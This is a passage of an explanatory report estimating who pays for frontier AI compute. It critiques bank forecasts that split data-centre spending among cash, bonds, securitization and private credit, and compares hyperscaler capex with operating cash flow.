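# Who Pays for Frontier AI Compute: Estimates of the Shares by Funding Source

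## What AI compute spending consists of and who pays for it

In the AI industry, compute means the specialised chips on which companies train AI models and run them for customers, along with the buildings, cooling and electricity the chips need. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that American spending on compute will average 3.63 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than canals, railways or highways took in their day.

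Capital expenditure (capex) is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. Large technology companies used to pay for it mostly from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before capex, but that is getting harder as capex grows. The combined capex of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh gives a projection of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. Lenders, shareholders and governments have to supply the difference, and several banks, academics and supervisors have tried to estimate how much comes from each.

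### Four totals

Estimating each funding source's share requires a total, and four different totals are called "AI spending."

The widest measure is spending on all data centres, including those that handle email, films and bank records. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), use a total of this kind in *Financing the AI boom*. They take the US Census Bureau's figure for data-centre construction, add three times that amount for equipment, and call the result AI-related investment. It was about 0.5 percent of American GDP when they wrote. They also count factories for chips and computer hardware, which doubles the figure to 1 percent.

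Nobody directly observes the part of data-centre spending that pays for AI work, so analysts estimate it from electrical capacity. In his March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh multiplied the cost per gigawatt (GW) of an AI campus by the 200 GW that American data centres might add by 2032, and got $8.2 trillion. But the 200 GW included planned data centres of every sort, so the result measures AI spending only if nearly all of the planned sites become AI campuses. His September draft instead estimated $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, based on 183 GW completed by 2032 at about $41 billion per GW, plus early spending on later projects.

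Hyperscaler capex is the best documented of the four because it comes from company accounts. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-centre owners, here the five companies above. Their capex includes some spending unrelated to AI and can leave out some AI spending. Amazon's $77 billion for the third quarter of 2026 went on its warehouse network as well as on data centres and AI servers, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026), a Russian trade report. When a hyperscaler rents a building, the landlord's construction bill may never appear in the tenant's capex. Writers often treat one total as if it were another. In June 2026 researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace put the year's spending by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, and worldwide spending on data centres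 by companies and governments at almost $1 trillion. They described the whole trillion as money for building "transformative AI", though some of it surely pays for ordinary cloud storage.

The narrowest total is spending on frontier training compute, the computing used to develop the most capable models, including experiments but not serving the models to users. The best evidence on it so far comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion for serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) subtracts that and up to $0.64 billion for free users, leaving at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic runs its machines as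 one shared pool and does not disclose how it splits the cost. The $5.93 billion is also a running cost, much of it in effect rent, so it is not directly comparable with the hyperscalers' purchases.

### What a campus costs

Van Nieuwerburgh's standard unit is a campus that draws 200 megawatts (MW), about as much power as 170,000 American households use, and costs roughly $8.2 billion. Of that, $5.6 billion goes to computing equipment, $2.2 billion to the building and its cooling and electrical systems, and $0.4 billion to new substations, transmission lines and grid connections.

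The building figure is 200 MW at $11 million per MW. For the equipment, the March draft assumes that AI chips occupy 70 percent of the capacity, or 140 MW, at $40 million per MW, which comes to $5.6 billion. The September draft instead counts racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of the power, leaving about 167 MW for computing. A current Nvidia rack of 72 chips draws about 142 kilowatts, so the campus holds some 1,170 racks. At $4 million each, the racks cost about $4.7 billion, which leaves $0.9 billion for networking, storage and other equipment.

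Van Nieuwerburgh's building cost is consistent with ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, which puts construction in the United States at $8–12 million per MW. The hardware cost is less certain. ChinaTalk prices the previous generation of the same Nvidia rack at $2.6 million, and at that price 1,170 racks would cost $3.0 billion, less than Van Nieuwerburgh's figure. The newer chip must account for part of the gap, but buyers do not publish what they pay. The BIS rule of thumb, a quarter for the building and three quarters for equipment, implies $6.6 billion of equipment for a $2.2 billion building, a billion more than Van Nieuwerburgh counts.

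A data center building can last for decades, but faster chips displace older ones every two or three years and nobody yet knows what a used chip is worth, as Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* points out. Lenders have therefore been more willing to finance buildings and power supplies than chips. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, hyperscalers spend their own money largely on equipment, while outside debt goes largely to buildings and power, though lending against chips has begun.

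### The companies that pay

Hyperscalers buy chips and buildings and also rent from others. Because they have investment-grade credit ratings, a landlord can borrow against a long lease with one of them.

Neoclouds are younger companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that rent out AI chips and usually buy them with borrowed money. They pay much more to borrow. In October 2026 a bond sell-off pushed the yield on some of CoreWeave's bonds to about 15 percent, and Nebius, which had failed to complete a bond sale in September, took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup instead, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Ngân hàng dè dặt với các khoản vay*.

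Data-centre developers are property companies and infrastructure funds that build and own sites and lease them to hyperscalers or other tenants. Frontier developers, by contrast, are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable AI models, whether or not they own the computers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote his March draft, and he describes them as in effect renting the hyperscalers' creditworthiness along with their machines. Anthropic may be moving away from this arrangement, as it plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

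The last payer is a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity that exists mainly on paper, set up to own an asset and borrow against it. In autumn 2026, the rocket company SpaceX created an SPV that sold $32 billion of bonds, bought chips and leased them to SpaceX. Sada El-Balad's *شركات التكنولوجيا تبتكر أساليب تمويل جديدة لتمويل استثمارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes the deal, relaying Bloomberg.

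### Where the payers get the money

A company can spend its operating cash flow without outside approval. If it spends cash and borrows in the same year, attributing its server purchases to one or the other requires a convention.

A corporate bond is tradable debt backed by the credit of the whole company. Buyers include insurers, pension funds and mutual funds. The company does not have to commit the money to a specific project. When Microsoft set out to sell $25 billion of bonds in November 2026, for example, the permitted uses included capital expenditure, share buybacks, acquisitions and repaying older debt.

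Banks lend directly, often through credit lines that the borrower draws on as needed. Private credit is lending that non-bank lenders negotiate directly with the borrower, outside the public markets. Aldasoro and colleagues describe these lenders as specialised funds that lend mostly to small and medium-sized firms and hold the loans to maturity. The term is now also used for deals that don't fit this description, such as Anthropic's $35 billion arrangement for access to Google chips.

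Asset-based finance is lending backed by specific assets or contracted payments, such as chips or leases, rather than by a company's general credit. In securitization, an arranger pools the rents or loans and sells bonds that are repaid from the pool. For data centres, these bonds are asset-backed securities (ABS) and commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS). Leasing similarly lets a tenant pay over years while the owner funds the purchase.

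Equity is money given in exchange for ownership, with no promise to repay. It includes shares sold on an exchange, private funding rounds at frontier developers, and the stakes that infrastructure and private-equity funds take in single projects. Sovereign funds, the investment funds that states own, mostly invest through equity, so a tally with separate lines for equity and sovereign money can easily count the same investment twice. Governments also help directly, with grants, loans and tax relief. American states commonly exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and a tally of payments misses this support because the state makes no payment.

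Suppliers sometimes fund their own customers, which is known as circular financing. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A chip maker can also guarantee a customer's loan. It pays only if the customer defaults, but the bank might not lend without the guarantee.

### Payers and savers, flows and stocks, promises and payments

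The company that pays for a server is seldom the owner of the savings behind it. A single institution may hold technology shares, units in an infrastructure fund, a private-credit vehicle, securities from an insurer and property debt, and believe it is diversified. According to the Chicago Booth article, these are legally separate investments that may all depend on demand for AI. Pension money reaches data centres by the same routes. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* cites nearly $700 billion committed by investors to direct-lending and infrastructure funds, though only some of that will go to AI. The same dollar can therefore be counted as both "private credit" and "pension savings", so a table of shares has to classify all funding at one level of the funding chain. Repayment depends on the customers who pay the rent, and Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su found that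 loans to separate projects may rely on the same few customers, according to Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*.

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that new private credit lending to AI firms exceeded $40 billion in 2025, and that outstanding private credit to these firms exceeded $200 billion. The new lending equals about a tenth of the hyperscalers' $400 billion of capex that year. Comparing the outstanding total with capex would give about half, but that total includes loans from earlier years, while capex covers a single year. Even the tenth is a rough figure, because the loans went to companies that the data provider PitchBook classifies under artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology, and many of those may never have built a data centre.

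Announced commitments exceed actual payments by the widest margin. The total of Anthropic's compute commitments is blacked out in the public filing, and outside estimates differ. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion with a Reuters report of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. The two figures are based on different documents and mix different terms, and much of the money is due after 2030. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion in half a year, a small fraction of either figure.

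Money raised can also remain unspent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. Amazon's new credit line, which ServerNews also reports, lets it borrow up to $80 billion between early 2027 and the third quarter of 2028. Counting either the money Anthropic raised or Amazon's credit line as 2026 compute spending would overstate spending by most of the amount.

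### Counting the same machines twice

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloud firm borrows $100 from a private-credit fund to buy servers. A frontier developer sells $100 of new shares and uses the money to rent those servers from the cloud firm. Someone who adds up the funding announcements would count $200 of funding for AI compute, half debt and half equity, even though the servers cost only $100.

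The overcount grows if the fund borrowed $50 from a bank to make the loan, since the tally may then reach $250. If the cloud firm bought the developer's shares, the tally can also include its $100 outlay, even though that money came back to it as rent.

Suppose a cloud firm borrows the full price of its machines and rents them to an AI developer, which pays the rent with its shareholders' money. Estimates usually avoid counting the same money twice by counting only the purchase of the machines, which makes them 100 percent debt-funded. That is right on the day of purchase. A few years later, the cloud firm has used the rent to repay its loan, and the developer's shareholders have paid for everything (leaving interest aside). This difference in dates is one reason two careful estimates of the "debt share" can disagree without either being wrong. Counting only purchases also leaves out the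 developer's shareholders, although the loan would probably not exist without them.

The funding shares matter because financial rules affect some of these sources much more than others. Bank supervisors can question a data-centre loan, and Japan's Financial Services Agency has already increased its oversight of such lending, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng. Securities law required Anthropic to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. But when Amazon buys chips with profits from its retail and cloud businesses, no lender or underwriter is involved, and a financial authority has little to work with beyond Amazon's published accounts.

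## Bank forecasts that divide future spending among funding sources

The most often quoted split comes from the investment bank Morgan Stanley. *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap* (Patkar, Tyler and colleagues, 2025) forecasts $2.9 trillion of global spending on data centres from 2025 through 2028 and divides it among five sources.

| Source of the money | Amount, 2025–2028 | Share of total | How the analysts arrived at it |
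|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' operating cash | $1.4 trillion | 48% | Forecast capex of $1.6 trillion, less the bonds |
| Corporate bonds | $200 billion | 7% | Judgement of how much the companies would want to borrow |
| ABS and CMBS | $150 billion | 5% | Assumed share of new American capacity |
| Private credit | $800 billion | 28% | 70% of the remainder |
| Other: private equity, venture capital, governments, banks | $350 billion | 12% | 30% of the remainder |

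The last four rows add up to $1.5 trillion, which the analysts call the financing gap. Three of the table's five rows come from subtraction rather than separate estimates, so an error in one number can carry over to another.

### The total

Patkar and colleagues based the $2.9 trillion on a forecast that the capacity of the world's data centres would grow from 56 GW in 2023 to 188 GW in 2028. They multiplied each year's new capacity by a cost per megawatt of around $11 million for an American building, $16.5 million for AI chips and servers, and $6.5 million for ordinary servers. This gave $1.3 trillion for buildings and $1.6 trillion for hardware. About $2.5 trillion of the total is for AI and the rest is for ordinary computing. The total excludes new power infrastructure, which they thought would cost at least another $300 billion.

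Morgan Stanley's model puts an AI site at roughly $28 million per MW, while Van Nieuwerburgh's standard campus costs $39 million per MW without its grid connection. Part of the difference comes from Morgan Stanley's assumption that the cost of chips and servers will fall from $19.2 million per MW in 2024 to $13.7 million in 2028. The model's spending on AI hardware implies about 86 GW of new AI capacity. At Van Nieuwerburgh's cost, that capacity would cost about $3.4 trillion, some $900 billion more than Morgan Stanley allows. This calculation assumes that both count megawatts in the same way. Unless the hyperscalers paid for some of the extra, the two bottom rows of the table would grow from a total of $1.15 trillion to about $2 trillion.

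The model also counts the whole cost of a data centre in the year it opens, but companies record much of their capex earlier, during construction. In a boom, their reported capex rises before the model's total does, so subtracting it from that total understates everyone else's spending.

### Cash and bonds

Patkar and colleagues calculated the $1.4 trillion cash contribution by taking the hyperscalers' expected capex of almost $1.6 trillion over the four years and subtracting the $200 billion they expected the companies to borrow. The result is not a forecast of how much cash the companies will have. Morgan Stanley's equity analysts expected them to generate almost $3 trillion of operating cash flow over the same period and return about $550 billion to shareholders, which would leave about $700 billion spare after capex. On those figures the hyperscalers could have paid for all their own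 capex and a good part of everyone else's, but Patkar and colleagues assumed that they would prefer to keep the spare money for acquisitions or as a reserve. They call their analysis basic, since some of the capex has nothing to do with data centres, and a chart in the note labels the $1.4 trillion a "Proxy / Plug".

Most of the financing gap therefore comes from spending by companies other than the hyperscalers, not from a shortage of cash at the hyperscalers. The world total exceeds hyperscaler capex by $1.3 trillion, which will be spent by landlords, neoclouds, firms that keep their own server rooms, and cloud companies outside the United States. Some of them will pay out of profits, but the table counts operating cash only for the hyperscalers. Patkar and colleagues name only American hyperscalers, so a Chinese cloud company that builds from its own earnings appears to count as a user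 of external capital.

To estimate bond funding, the analysts first calculated how much the companies could borrow without being downgraded. S&P, a rating agency, had said it might downgrade Alphabet if the company's net debt stayed above one year of EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), which S&P forecast at $172 billion for 2025. Alphabet had $55 billion more cash than debt on S&P's measure, so it could borrow $227 billion. The same calculation gave $132 billion for Microsoft and $175 billion for Amazon, whose limit was one and a half times EBITDA. Together the three could borrow more than $500 billion.

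Patkar and colleagues did not think the companies would want to borrow that much. Shareholders might mark down a company that borrowed heavily for equipment that could soon be obsolete, and in mid-2025 the companies' cash still covered their spending. The analysts therefore used the bond market to find a lower figure. AT&T and Comcast, the largest borrowers outside finance, each had a little over $80 billion of bonds in the main index of American investment-grade debt. If investors would hold at most $85 billion from any one technology company, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon could borrow about $150 billion more between them. An extra $200 billion would raise technology's share of the index from 9.6 to about 12 percent. The analysts considered that reasonable and settled on $200 billion, which they also called a plug.

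The bond figure has less influence on the split than it seems to. Because the cash row is capex minus bonds, the bonds cancel out when the analysts subtract both rows from the total:

*private credit = 70% × (total spending − hyperscaler capex − securitization)*

If the hyperscalers borrow an extra $100 billion for the same capex, the cash estimate falls by $100 billion, the financing gap widens by the same amount, and the private credit estimate doesn't change. In Morgan Stanley's podcast *How Credit Markets Could Finance AI’s Trillion Dollar Gap* (2025), Patkar said that the four largest hyperscalers could issue over $600 billion of new debt without hurting their ratings. If he had used $600 billion in the forecast, cash would have paid for about 34 percent of the total instead of 48 percent, and the gap would have been $1.9 trillion.

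Bond sales by the five largest hyperscalers passed the four-year forecast of $200 billion in less than two years. Mondaq's *The Financing Problem Behind the AI Infrastructure Boom* reports that these companies sold about $121 billion of bonds in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026. However, the forecast covered only additional debt, and some of the sales may have replaced older debt.

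### Securitization

The $150 billion is the only row that the analysts built up from data on the market it describes. Since 2018, data-centre owners had sold a little over $50 billion of dollar-denominated ABS and CMBS. These bonds were backed by rents or buildings representing about 4 GW of American capacity, close to a tenth of the 42 GW installed. Patkar and colleagues assumed that owners would securitize a growing share of new capacity, up to 25 percent by 2028, and that annual sales would rise from $17 billion in 2025 to $62 billion in 2028.

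In the model, the United States adds about 21 GW in 2028. A quarter of that is 5.3 GW, so borrowing $62 billion comes to nearly $12 million per MW, roughly the full cost of constructing the building. The assumption is at least in line with past deals, which raised about $13 million per MW by the same calculation.

A harder problem is that these bonds seldom pay for construction. An owner usually sells them once a tenant has moved in, and often uses the money to repay the construction loan. Suppose a private-credit fund lends $100 for a building in 2026 and the owner sells $100 of ABS in 2027 to repay the fund. The Morgan Stanley table rightly counts the $100 once, but puts it in the ABS row even though the fund financed the purchase. If the table classified spending by who paid at the time of purchase, most of the $150 billion would move to banks and private credit. Patkar and colleagues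 acknowledge that financing can change form in this way and that they may undercount some sources as a result.

### The 70/30 assumption

After cash, bonds and securitization, $1.15 trillion remains to be funded. Patkar and colleagues wrote that there were too many unknowns to estimate what would fill this gap, so they assumed that private credit would supply 70 percent and all other sources 30 percent. That gives $805 billion and $345 billion, which they rounded to $800 billion and $350 billion. Both figures, which later writers cite as forecasts for private credit and "other capital," therefore come from applying an assumed ratio to a single residual.

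The analysts wrote that projections several years out involve "admittedly some guesswork", and that sovereign spending is especially hard to estimate. Saudi Arabia, France, South Korea and China had all announced plans, but nobody knew whether the governments would spend surplus cash, borrow, or invest through their sovereign funds. In the last case the money might already be counted in the private-credit row, because sovereign funds invest in private credit. On the podcast Patkar described the $350 billion as a "plug" and a catch-all.

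Patkar and colleagues based the ratio on evidence from individual projects. Lenders often advance 70 to 80 percent of a data centre's value. At Abilene in Texas, the first site of the Stargate programme that OpenAI announced in January 2025, construction loans of about $9.4 billion covered 63 percent of a $15 billion venture. A partnership of BlackRock, Microsoft and others planned to invest as much as $100 billion using $30 billion of equity, which would make the total 70 percent debt. The plan for Stargate as a whole was to use only 10 to 20 percent equity. Patkar and colleagues added that private-equity funds were having trouble selling their older investments, so new equity was unlikely to match new credit dollar for dollar.

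These examples support a debt share of anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent. The analysts used them to set the share of private credit at 70 percent, but private credit is only one kind of debt, and the analysts count bank loans in the other 30 percent. In one of the examples, Abilene, JPMorgan made the first $2.3 billion of the loans, according to the Bloomberg story that the note cites, so that part belongs in the 30 percent. If a project is 70 percent debt and banks provide a third of that debt, private credit supplies only 47 percent of the money.

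A 50/50 split of the same $1.15 trillion would put private credit at $575 billion, and an 80/20 split would put it at $920 billion. Both figures are calculated from Morgan Stanley's residual and are not the bank's forecasts. The $345 billion difference is about as large as the bond and securitization rows combined.

Even the low figure of $800 billion would require private credit to supply $200 billion a year, while Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS counted just over $40 billion of new private credit to AI firms in 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. Patkar and colleagues include private placements of investment-grade debt, infrastructure loans, construction loans and almost any other financing that a non-bank negotiates directly. They also call the $800 billion an "opportunity" for lenders, which is looser than a prediction of what lenders will do.

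### JPMorgan's forecast

JPMorgan Chase published its own forecast four months later, which Bloomberg reported and InvestmentNews republished as *AI’s $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025). Strategists led by Tarek Hamid expected the build-out to cost at least $5 trillion over five years and possibly $7 trillion. They expected investment-grade bonds to supply $1.5 trillion, leveraged finance (the bonds and loans of companies with weaker credit ratings) $150 billion, and securitization up to $40 billion a year. The largest part would come from the hyperscalers themselves, though Bloomberg gives no figure. The strategists suggested that private credit and governments could help cover the remaining gap of $1.4 trillion.

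The two forecasts cover different numbers of years, so yearly averages are the fairest way to compare them. The figures are calculated from the published totals, taking JPMorgan's as $5 trillion.

| Billions of dollars a year | Morgan Stanley, July 2025 | JPMorgan, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' cash | 350 | 350 (what remains) |
| Investment-grade bonds | 50 | 300 |
| Leveraged finance | no row | 30 |
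| Securitization | 38 | up to 40 |
| Private credit, governments and other | 288 | 280 |
| Total | 725 | 1,000 |

Nearly all of the difference between the Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan forecasts is in bonds. Morgan Stanley's analysts thought the hyperscalers would be reluctant to borrow, but JPMorgan's strategists had already seen them borrow. Meta had just sold $30 billion of bonds, drawing the largest volume of orders in the history of the investment-grade market, and investors were ready to lend another $18 billion for an Oracle campus. Other banks' forecasts fell in between. Bank of America expected the five largest hyperscalers to borrow about $140 billion a year for three years, according to a Mondaq article. The article also says JPMorgan forecast $300 billion a year for all "AI and data center related financing", but Bloomberg's account implies that this figure covers only investment-grade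 bonds, so the article seems to describe a forecast for one market as a forecast for all of them.

The close match in the other rows gives little reason for confidence. JPMorgan's $350 billion a year for cash is what is left of $5 trillion after the other items. The hyperscalers were then spending $500 billion a year on capex, and if they kept that up entirely from cash, the total would be $5.75 trillion, still within JPMorgan's range. The bottom rows, $288 billion and $280 billion a year, are also residuals and could agree by chance. Morgan Stanley's includes venture capital, private equity and bank loans, while JPMorgan's, as Bloomberg describes it, includes only private credit and governments.

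### What happened to the forecasts in 2026

Goldman Sachs' *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role* (2026) reports that the bank raised its forecast of hyperscaler capex for 2025 through 2030 from $4.5 trillion to $5.3 trillion after a single round of quarterly results. The forecast covers only Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, according to Reuters' *Private infra, real estate capital to play larger financing role* (2026). It is still larger than JPMorgan's total of $5 trillion, which covers the whole build-out.

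In that article, Goldman's analysts discuss how much each source can provide but do not divide the $5.3 trillion among them. Hyperscalers already account for a large share of new corporate borrowing, and some bond investors have rules against holding too much debt from one company, so Goldman expects these limits to bind "somewhat more" in the coming years. It thinks private funds have more capacity. In September 2025, infrastructure funds had almost $400 billion of uninvested money and property funds had $600 billion. The combined total is about what the hyperscalers may spend in a single year, and the funds did not raise it only for data centres.

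Forecasts for 2026 alone rose just as quickly. Goldman Sachs put the average forecast among Wall Street analysts at $527 billion after the third-quarter results of 2025, and at about $800 billion in a later article. Mondaq reports that JPMorgan raised its forecast by $173 billion within the year, to $697 billion. Moody's, a rating agency that borrowers pay for ratings but that does not arrange the deals, expected about $785 billion from six companies including CoreWeave, according to Fortune (2026). Patkar and colleagues had forecast $664 billion for all data centres worldwide in 2026.

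The Morgan Stanley split doesn't work with the new capex figures. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $416 billion for 2025, $777 billion for 2026, about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and $1.2 trillion for 2028. The four-year total is about $3.5 trillion, more than twice the $1.6 trillion that Patkar and colleagues used and well above their world total of $2.9 trillion. Using Vanguard's total in their formula, with the other numbers unchanged, gives private credit and "other" a combined total of minus $740 billion. Vanguard may count a different set of companies, and capex includes warehouses and sites that will open after 2028, but these differences are unlikely to explain a doubling. Updating the split requires a new world total, including a new estimate of spending by companies other than the hyperscalers. Goldman's economists put worldwide AI-related investment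 in 2026 at $1 trillion. Hyperscaler capex is $800 billion, some of it unrelated to AI, which leaves at least $200 billion for everyone else.

Morgan Stanley has raised several of these inputs. In June 2026 its analysts expected hyperscaler capex to top $1 trillion in 2027, according to The Star's *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026). They also expected AI-related borrowing of more than $570 billion in 2026, according to Baltimore Star's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*, whereas the three debt rows of the 2025 split average $288 billion a year. The new figure may include borrowers that the split left out, such as chip makers, so it can't simply replace the old one. By September the analysts expected capex at the four largest hyperscalers to grow 57 percent in 2027, while estimates of their free cash flow kept falling, according to the Greek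 business report *Πώς η AI πέρασε από την τεχνολογική κούρσα στην κούρσα της χρηματοδότησης* from Newmoney.

Yet the old split was still being cited in 2026. In Morgan Stanley's *AI's $3 Trillion Question* (2026), a panel discussion in March, Tyler recalled the previous summer's conclusion that cash could fund about half of the total and that private credit would lead the rest. She also cited an estimate of about $700 billion in capex for 2026. Added to the $416 billion for 2025, that would use up $1.1 trillion of the original $1.6 trillion in two years. In September, Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), a law firm's guide for investors, quoted the $2.9 trillion total and the $1.5 trillion gap beside Goldman's $5.3 trillion without mentioning that the Morgan Stanley figures were almost fourteen months old. It also said the $2.9 trillion covered power infrastructure,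 which Patkar and colleagues had excluded.

Two of the 2025 analysts, Tirupattur and Patkar, have since revised their view of which firms can borrow in which markets. They expect the four biggest hyperscalers to keep investing despite higher borrowing costs, and lower-rated firms to lose access to unsecured credit and turn to secured financing, according to EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing*. If they are right, the largest companies will rely on the bond market, which had only a small share in the 2025 forecast, and weaker firms will use asset-based lending. The 2025 argument for asset-based lending depended heavily on the quality of hyperscaler tenants.

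### The banks' stake in the answer

Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs earn fees by arranging the bonds and loans whose volume they forecast. The Morgan Stanley note discloses that the bank seeks business from the companies it covers and may have a conflict of interest. According to its disclosures, its fixed-income analysts' pay depends partly on the bank's revenues, including those from capital markets, though not on particular transactions. Morgan Stanley's fees from arranging debt and equity of every kind rose by more than 60 percent to $2.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which moved it from fourth place worldwide to second, behind JPMorgan. 赵, in *AI烧钱背后，华尔街发明了一门新生意*, takes these figures from the *Financial Times*, which describes Morgan Stanley as the main designer of AI financing structures. Morgan Stanley's designs include a $3.2 billion bond for the data-centre company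 TeraWulf, backed by Google's credit.

Such a bank gains if investors believe that the need for outside money is great and that lending it is safe. There is little evidence that Morgan Stanley exaggerated the need, since its 2025 figures for capex and bonds both turned out far too low, even though it earns fees on bonds as well. The conflict of interest matters more for its reassurances. Patkar and colleagues wrote that they did not expect a financing bottleneck, and their confidence in the hyperscalers' cash rested on their colleagues' forecast that revenue from generative AI would grow from $45 billion in 2024 to $1.1 trillion in 2028. They compared the boom with the late 1990s, when heavy corporate borrowing ended in a wave of defaults, but judged it too early to worry. FT Alphaville's *What'll happen if we spend nearly $3tn on data centres* criticised the bank for mentioning that episode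 only in passing. JPMorgan's strategists, whose bank earns the same kind of fees, named a repeat of the telecoms bubble as their biggest fear.

The chief executives have been more expansive than their analysts. At a summit in Hong Kong in November 2026, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley said the hyperscalers could invest $800 billion to $1 trillion a year for seven to twelve years, and called a total of $10–15 trillion reasonable. His yearly figures add up to $5.6–12 trillion, so reaching $15 trillion would require spending by other companies too. David Solomon of Goldman Sachs said at the same event that the main obstacle was the cost of capital, not its availability. Newmoney's *Επενδύσεις έως 15 τρισ. δολάρια για την AI την επόμενη δεκαετία* reports both remarks and notes that the banks are arranging these financings.

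There is still a good case for using the forecasts. Records of bond sales or loans can measure one channel well but not its share of the total, and a bank that tries to account for every dollar has to state its assumptions about the channels nobody records. Banks also have practical knowledge that outsiders lack, such as how a rating agency will treat a new lease or how much of one company's debt an insurer will hold. Most importantly, Patkar and colleagues published enough of their working for readers to find the 70/30 assumption, change it and see how the results change. Readers cannot do this with JPMorgan's split, at least as Bloomberg reports it.

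Some rows are more reliable than others. The securitization estimate starts from a public record of deals, and two banks independently reached similar figures. The bond forecast was a judgement about what managers would want, and managers changed their minds within months. The private-credit figure is safe to quote only with the 70 percent figure used to calculate it. The cash row is the easiest to replace, because the hyperscalers publish their operating cash flow and capex every quarter.

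## Company accounts: capital spending compared with operating cash flow

Each hyperscaler's quarterly cash-flow statement shows its operating cash flow, the money it invested, and the money it raised from or returned to lenders and shareholders. To estimate how much AI spending the hyperscalers could pay for themselves, analysts divide capital spending by operating cash flow. A company with $100 of operating cash flow that spends $80 on servers has a ratio of 80 percent and could have paid for all of them from that cash. If it spends $125, the ratio is 125 percent, and the cash could have covered at most 80 percent of the spending. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending. A company with negative free cash flow has to spend savings, borrow or sell shares.

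Company accounts record past spending and cash flow, so they are much firmer than a bank's forecast. But the ratio of capital spending to operating cash flow shows only how much a company could have paid for from its operations. Estimating the share it did fund that way requires a further rule, and analysts differ on which rule to use.

### Capex overtakes operating cash flow

Van Nieuwerburgh compiled a yearly series for the five hyperscalers in his September 2026 draft for the Brookings Institution, and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued the draft as a working paper in October. A *Financial Times* column carried by the *Irish Times* gives his figures for three of the years. The operating cash flow figures in this table are calculated from his capex and his surplus or shortfall.

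| Five hyperscalers, billions of dollars | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 97 | 416 | 801 |
| Operating cash flow | 252 | 603 | 708 |
| Surplus or shortfall | +155 | +187 | −93 |
| Capex as a share of operating cash flow | 38% | 69% | 113% |

Between 2020 and 2025, capex more than quadrupled and operating cash flow more than doubled, but the surplus of operating cash flow over capex still grew. In 2026, capex is forecast to grow by 93 percent, to $801 billion, and operating cash flow by 17 percent, to $708 billion. Operating cash flow could then cover at most 88 percent of capex.

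Forecasts of 2026 capex kept rising, so the 88 percent depends on the date of the forecast, and a ratio for 2026 means little without that date. The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* gives Wall Street's average forecast as about $485 billion in January and $730 billion in July. With the same $708 billion of cash, the ratio is 69 percent using the January forecast and 103 percent using the July one, though the two forecasts may not cover exactly the same companies.

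Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast of $708 billion in operating cash flow for the year now looks low. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, compiled the five companies' results for January to September from financial reports and market data. Their operations generated $542.9 billion, 29 percent more than a year earlier, and they spent $556.9 billion on capex, about twice as much as a year earlier. To reach the forecast, they would have to generate only $165 billion in the last quarter, less than their average of $181 billion in the first three. The last quarter is usually the strongest because Amazon collects so much cash during the holiday season. In 2025 the companies generated about $182 billion in the last quarter (Van Nieuwerburgh's total for that year minus the first nine months), compared with an average of $140 billion in the first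 three.

If operating cash flow also grows by 29 percent in the final quarter of 2026, it will total about $778 billion for the year. The shortfall would then be $23 billion instead of $93 billion, and operating cash flow could cover 97 percent of capex. That percentage is only a rough upper figure, because the estimate combines two data sets that may differ in how they treat Oracle, whose financial year does not follow the calendar. The $801 billion capex figure is less uncertain, because the companies have to spend another $244 billion to reach it and the four largest alone plan to spend $232 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a *Financial Times* report.

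Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, approached the same question through growth rates. Its researchers took the quarterly filings of the five companies from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 and fitted an exponential curve to each series. Capex was growing by about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow by about 23 percent, so the ratio between them was rising by a factor of 1.70/1.23, or 1.38, each year. Starting from 69 percent in the middle of 2025, the time needed to reach 100 percent is

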